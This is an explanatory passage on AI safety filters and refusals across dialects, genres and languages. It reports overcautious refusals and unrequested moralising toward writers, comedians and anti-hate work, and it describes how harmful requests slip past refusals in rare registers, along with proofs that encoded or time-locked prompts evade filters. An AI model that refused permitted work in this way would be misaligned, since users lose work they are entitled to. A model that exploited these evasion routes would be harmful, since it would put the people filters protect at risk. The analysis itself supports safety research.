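Members of some groups use slurs that target them as terms of affection or pride. In 2021, HateCheck tested four hate speech filters, which correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of such uses. The filters handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

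The correct label can depend on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from the affected communities to judge 100 texts for each of three slurs. They said whether they would want a filter to report each text if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes with the 0-to-1 score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter.

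For the n-word, the filter's scores differed from community members' judgments by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. The filter therefore scored the texts much as community members would if an outsider had written them. For a slur against women, the filter's scores were slightly closer to the judgments for authors in the group.

The participants also disagreed with one another. Their agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hiring annotators from a community would therefore not produce one correct label for every text. Chance and colleagues recruited a small sample through groups for AI researchers, whose views may not be typical.

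Even neutral names for a group can set off a filter. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guard models on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one simpler filter had flagged, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two guard models showed the same pattern, and the sentences they flagged overlapped considerably with those flagged by a plain list of sexual words.

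Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure can't be generalized to all flags. The students were also deciding whether to remove a document, not whether a chatbot should reply to it.

Refusals can block work against abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts without the hate. The models refused or added unrequested moral advice in 2.7% to 32.5% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Posts about nationality were over-represented among these failures by a factor of 1.63 and posts about religion by 1.49, while posts about gender and sex were under-represented.

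Swearing does not explain most of the failures. In HateXplain, the dataset with the highest failure rates, only about a fifth of the affected posts contained a swear word. Im and colleagues suspect that the dataset's many names for social groups made the models overestimate the harm.

### What creative writers report

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) reports on interviews with 20 comedians who had tried writing with chatbots in 2023. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. Another found that the model would write one from the perspective of a white man. A comedian who writes dark material said the model seemed to take it for a sign of suicide risk and stopped helping. A fourth had to replace the terms "white supremacy" and "terrorist" in order to write about racism. Several thought moderation came too early, because writers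 try out offensive or clumsy ideas and then discard them.

In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), a writer complained that every story ended with a moral. A refusal count would miss this problem because the model did write the story. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) still found unrequested moralising in 25% of 24 scripted writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, and softening of the tone in 20.8%. Softening appeared in half of the folktales, but that was only three sessions. Moralising was more common with harmless subjects, such as making breakfast, than with dark ones, such as serial killers.

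How a model refuses also affects writers. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot refuse ordinary requests, such as drafting an outline, from 22 creative writers. Refusals prompted some of them to look for ideas elsewhere, and most wanted an explanation and an alternative. One said that being refused when the idea was already clear would only spoil the enjoyment. The study did not test safety refusals, so it cannot show how writers would react to a model that treats their story as dangerous.

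### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 fan fiction requests is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In 1,000 requests, it flags on average

0.001 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 0.9 harmful requests

0.999 × 0.02 × 1,000 ≈ 20 harmless requests

The filter raises about 21 flags, of which about one is correct. On a test set where half of the requests are harmful, about 98% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Developers therefore can't use a filter's accuracy on a balanced test to predict how many of its flags will be wrong in a particular community.

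Reducing false alarms helps, but they have to become very rare. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in real conversations. If a fan fiction filter flagged only 0.38% of harmless requests, about four in five of its flags would still be wrong.

A second check can remove many of the false flags. Suppose it is applied only to the 21 flagged requests, and keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, about three flags remain and more than a quarter are correct. However, the two checks together catch only 81% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the first filter alone.

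### Labelling a whole genre unsafe

A developer could block all fan fiction instead of judging each request. In 10,000 requests at the same rate of harm, the original filter would catch nine of the ten harmful requests and block about 200 harmless ones. A ban would also catch the tenth, but it would block about 9,800 more harmless requests, and whoever sent the tenth could ask again in another form.

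Such a ban would affect a lot of ordinary use. Fan fiction made up about one in six of the English conversations in WildChat, although a small group of heavy users produced many of them. Labelling the genre unsafe in training data would have a similar effect, because the model could learn to refuse requests because they include familiar characters or a romantic plot.

Genre can also make content acceptable. OpenAI's rule on erotica and extreme gore, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), allows exceptions for creative and historical contexts, among others. In an example given with the rule, the model still declines to write an explicit story about sex on a train. The word "story" alone therefore doesn't determine whether a request is acceptable, and the model has to consider what the story would contain.

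### When more false alarms are acceptable

The case for a cautious filter depends on how bad each error is. If blocking a request really prevents the harm, a filter does more good than damage when

harm from answering one harmful request ÷ cost of refusing one harmless request > harmless requests flagged ÷ harmful requests caught

In the fan fiction example, the right-hand side is 20 ÷ 0.9, or about 22, so answering a harmful request would have to be more than 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is unlikely for a slightly too explicit love scene, but likely for usable instructions for a serious crime.

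For the worst harms, the argument can hold even when harmful requests are extremely rare. If one request in a million were for help with a biological weapon, the same filter would stop about 22,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. Preventing a weapon that could kill thousands of people might still justify that.

This argument supports stricter filters for dangerous topics in any register, but not for a dialect or genre as such. The calculation also has to use each community's own error rate. If the filter wrongly flagged 8% of one community's harmless requests instead of 2%, the threshold would rise from 22 to about 89, so a filter that was beneficial on average could still do that community more harm than good.

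## Whether coverage can be adequate

Whether safety data can cover registers adequately depends on the standard. The strictest standard is full representation, which requires training examples in every register that people use. A weaker one is generalization, which requires the model to refuse harmful requests in registers missing from its training. A developer can also accept that some refusals will fail and set a limit on the remaining harm. Full representation is unattainable, and models generalize unevenly. A limit on harm is more realistic, but it is hard to verify that a model stays within it for rare registers and the worst harms.

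### Representing every register

Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider it impossible to put every rewording of a harmful request into the training data. Registers pose the same problem, because a few are very common and most are rare. Suppose people write to a chatbot in 10,000 registers, and the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. Covering the top 100 registers would then cover 53% of requests. Covering the top 1,000 would raise that to 76%, and the remaining 24% would be spread across 9,000 registers.

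Topics and languages multiply the work. With 100 languages, the 600 combinations of register and type of harm counted earlier become 60,000, and the people checking the requests would have to know every register in every language. Registers also combine, as when two players write a roleplay in Singlish full of gaming slang.

Even a complete dataset would go out of date. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words.

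Most of GPT-4o's decline probably occurred because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. They seem to have fallen from about half of the posts in 2017 to about 30% in 2022, judging by the scores of one small model in the study that apparently labelled every post harmless. F1 for hateful posts drops when they become rarer, even if a model catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of harmless posts. The smaller share of hateful posts would by itself have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.64.

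The study's other experiment is better evidence that new words cause errors. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differed in only one word. One version contained a recent coinage or a word with a new meaning, and the other contained an older equivalent. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. This experiment also measured hate speech detection rather than refusals.

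### Refusing in registers missing from the training data

A model doesn't need examples in every register if it represents the meaning of a request in much the same way however someone words it, because a refusal learned in one register could then apply in another. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), for example, examines whether the internal signal behind refusals is the same in different languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reports that the 2025 study found a largely shared signal among languages in which models already refused reliably.

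Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages. Halfway through the model's layers, the harm direction in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 (1 means identical) with the harm direction in each of five Indian languages.

The refusal forms later in the model, where processing differs more between languages. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialised components, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan compared the experts most associated with harmful requests in English and in the Indian languages. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the score fell from 0.43 in the middle of the model to 0.03 at the end. They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. A model can therefore detect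 that a request in some language is harmful and still fail to refuse it.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with three models and 23 languages, grouped by how much web text exists in each. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the group with the most text, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the group with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

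In that last group, a harm signal learned from the ten best-resourced languages still separated most harmful requests from harmless ones. But the signal was weaker there, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models refuse. One or two harmful examples in a language, and the same number of harmless ones, were often enough to set a better threshold for a classifier that used the signal.

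Aziz and colleagues then used such a classifier to strengthen or remove the signal while the models generated text. With 32 examples of each kind per language, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. This suggests that developers may need only a small sample in each language to adjust what the model has already learned. However, the approach is limited, because many harmful requests still got through. Thresholds set in one language worked almost as well in others for Gemma 2 9B, but much less well for Llama 3.1 8B.

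Ivanova's results show how uneven generalization can be. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance means that the model did not refuse, so some answers may have been harmless or confused. In Belarusian, a separate measure put harmful answers at about 16%. WildGuard assigned the labels, and it missed almost all harmful Tamil text in the Singapore tests, so the highest rates are the least certain.

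None of these four studies tested dialects or genres. A dialect of English shares much more with standard English than Tajik does, which should help refusals carry over. Refusals may carry over less easily to other genres, because genres also change what the user seems to want.

Register gaps differ between developers, which is evidence that they are not fixed. In verse, the gap ranged from 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's. In the later test of five other literary styles, Galisai and colleagues found unsafe-response rates of around 42% for OpenAI and Qwen, and above 65% for several other developers. Filters may explain some of these differences. Every developer still had a substantial gap in the five styles. These results show that gaps can be much smaller than in most models, but not that training can close them in every register.

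A model can have smaller gaps in its refusals without wrongly refusing more harmless requests. After light retraining on past-tense refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to past-tense requests than Llama-3 8B, and it wrongly refused 6% of harmless requests, compared with 19% for Llama-3 8B.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Several theoretical papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no safeguard can stop all harmful output. These assumptions matter because most users are not trying to defeat a safeguard.

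Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two parts:

model = α × (ill-behaved part) + (1 − α) × (well-behaved part)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the user writes anything. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights towards whichever part was more likely to produce it. If α is above zero and the two parts differ enough, some prompt will make the whole model act almost like its ill-behaved part. The number of sentences required is at most

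(1 ÷ β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where β measures how different the two parts are and ε is how closely the model has to match the ill-behaved part. With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α at one in a billion, the limit is about five sentences. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences. For models from the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated values of β between 5 and 20.

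The theorem does not show how often people write such prompts by accident. Writing in a dialect would have this effect only if the ill-behaved part were much more likely to produce that dialect than the well-behaved part, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. It also covers the model without any filters, and does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely. The experiments concerned behaviours such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views, rather than dangerous instructions.

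Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge text by its meaning. Their first argument, about computer programs, uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers because it assumes unlimited memory, although detecting malicious software is difficult in practice.

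Glukhov and colleagues' second argument also holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and that the user may be able to decode it when the filter cannot. Any harmless-looking text could then encode a harmful one, so a consistent filter would have to allow everything or block everything. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

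This argument does not apply to people writing in their own dialect. A secret code works because the filter can't decode it, but thousands or millions of people can read a dialect, and a filter can be trained on their writing.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter can protect a model more powerful than itself. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until a set amount of computation has been done. If such puzzles exist, some models can read a hidden harmful request that any much faster filter would miss. A related proof covers filters on the model's answers, including filters that use more computation than the model.

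Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, but reply that attacks on cryptographic systems have often begun as theoretical curiosities. They conclude that a model needs good judgement of its own because outside filters cannot supply it. The proof concerns carefully engineered prompts. Ordinary requests in an unfamiliar register can create a similar mismatch, for example when a chatbot handles Tamil better than its guard model does, but developers can fix that by training a better guard model.

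In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter without errors exists only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rules forbid. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

Infinitely many texts can still make up a tiny share of what a model writes. Amer and colleagues show that, for any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that. Such a filter can use a finite list of texts that covers nearly all of the model's output, allowing the permitted texts on the list and blocking everything else. Nobody could write such a list in practice, but because one exists, the theorem sets no minimum on the average error. If a model's answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle,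 though there may be no general way to find it.

Experiments also suggest that zero harmful output is the wrong target. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026), the estimated rate of harmful output fell as filters used more computation, but always levelled off above zero. It is more useful for developers to measure the remaining rate in each register.

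### Setting a limit on remaining harm

Amer and colleagues recommend that a safety policy specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate, for what use and against what kind of adversary, and who reviews the mistakes. For example, a developer could promise that in each tested register the model will give usable answers to at most 1% of requests for help with a serious crime. It would also set a limit on wrongful refusals.

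A model's average unsafe-response rate across registers can describe the risk from people who write as they normally do, but the risk from people who look for a way around refusals depends on its weakest register. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 1% of harmful requests in each of 49 registers and 60% in one other. If harmful requests are spread evenly across all 50, the average is about 2.2%, but an attacker who finds the weak register succeeds 60% of the time.

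The expected harm from attackers is at least

share of uses by attackers × their success rate × harm from one success

Amer and colleagues point out that this holds whatever the filter's average error. If attackers account for one in 10,000 uses and succeed 5% of the time, they get five harmful answers per million uses. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude poems but not if they are working instructions for a weapon, so the limit has to be stricter for severe harms.

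Strict limits on failure rates are hard to verify. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and many dialects have too few available testers for that. Small tests can also miss failures that would happen often on a popular service. If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding a failure, but 100 million requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

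Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows, so researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A forecast from plain English requests could still be badly wrong for a register that was missing from the test.

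For severe harms, developers also need safeguards that don't depend on wording. Some models can take actions, such as running code or sending money, as well as write text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every action on a list of harmful ones without stopping any others, if it sees each action and can block it. A bank transfer is the same action whether the user asked for it in Scots or in standard English. Such a monitor can't help when the text of an answer is itself harmful.

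Legislation can require developers to manage risks continuously. Ball and colleagues note that Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires an effective risk management system for AI it classifies as high-risk. However, many general chatbots may fall outside that category.

### Finding and repairing new gaps

A model that meets its limit at release may not meet it a year later. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), which draws many of its examples from medicine, recommends regular retesting because language changes, as when "Zika" entered medical records, and because the underlying model can change even if the software built on it stays the same. If a company buys access to a chatbot, a fix may therefore stop working when the supplier updates the model.

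Developers have to look at real requests to find new registers, and many of those requests are private. They could sample conversations at random, remove names, and show staff only how many conversations are in each register. However, privacy protections commonly hide any group with very few members, which would hide the rare registers the sample was meant to find. Removing names may not be enough either, because a distinctive way of writing can identify someone in a small community. Developers could instead pay volunteers to share their conversations, although volunteers may write differently from other users.

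Random samples are better for discovering registers than for measuring refusals. If a register makes up one in 10,000 requests and 1% of those are harmful, a sample of a million requests would contain about 100 in that register, of which about one would be harmful. After a sample reveals a register, researchers still need a paired test to measure the gap in refusals.

Members of the community can write requests for that test, check the judge model's labels and identify wrongful refusals. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that affected communities are often absent from red teaming or have only a token role, and that existing frameworks don't explain how to include them. Some projects ask communities for advice but leave every decision to the developer. Amer and colleagues argue that the people responsible for oversight need enough information, time and authority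 to challenge results, change the rules or suspend a system. For a dialect, that could mean letting its speakers demand a new test when they report a problem.

The time a developer takes to repair a gap matters as much as the gap's size:

extra harmful answers = harmful requests per day × register gap × days until repair

Suppose people send a model 200 harmful requests a day in a new slang, and it refuses them 20 percentage points less often than the same requests in standard English. The model then gives 40 extra harmful answers a day, which adds up to 3,600 if the gap lasts 90 days and 400 if it lasts ten. Two developers whose models have the same gap could therefore cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how quickly they close it.

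Measuring only the time from discovery to repair would favour developers who rarely look for problems. Suppose one developer finds a gap after 80 days and fixes it in ten, while another finds it after one day and fixes it in 20. The first has the shorter repair time, but its users were exposed for 90 days, compared with 21 for the second developer's users. Developers can often tell from logs when a register first appeared, so they could report the time to discovery as well.

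A repair should count as finished only when the unsafe-response rate in that register is below its limit and the wrongful-refusal rate has not risen above its own limit. A small guard model that takes minutes to retrain can provide temporary protection while the developer works on the chatbot itself, but it needs to pass the same two checks.
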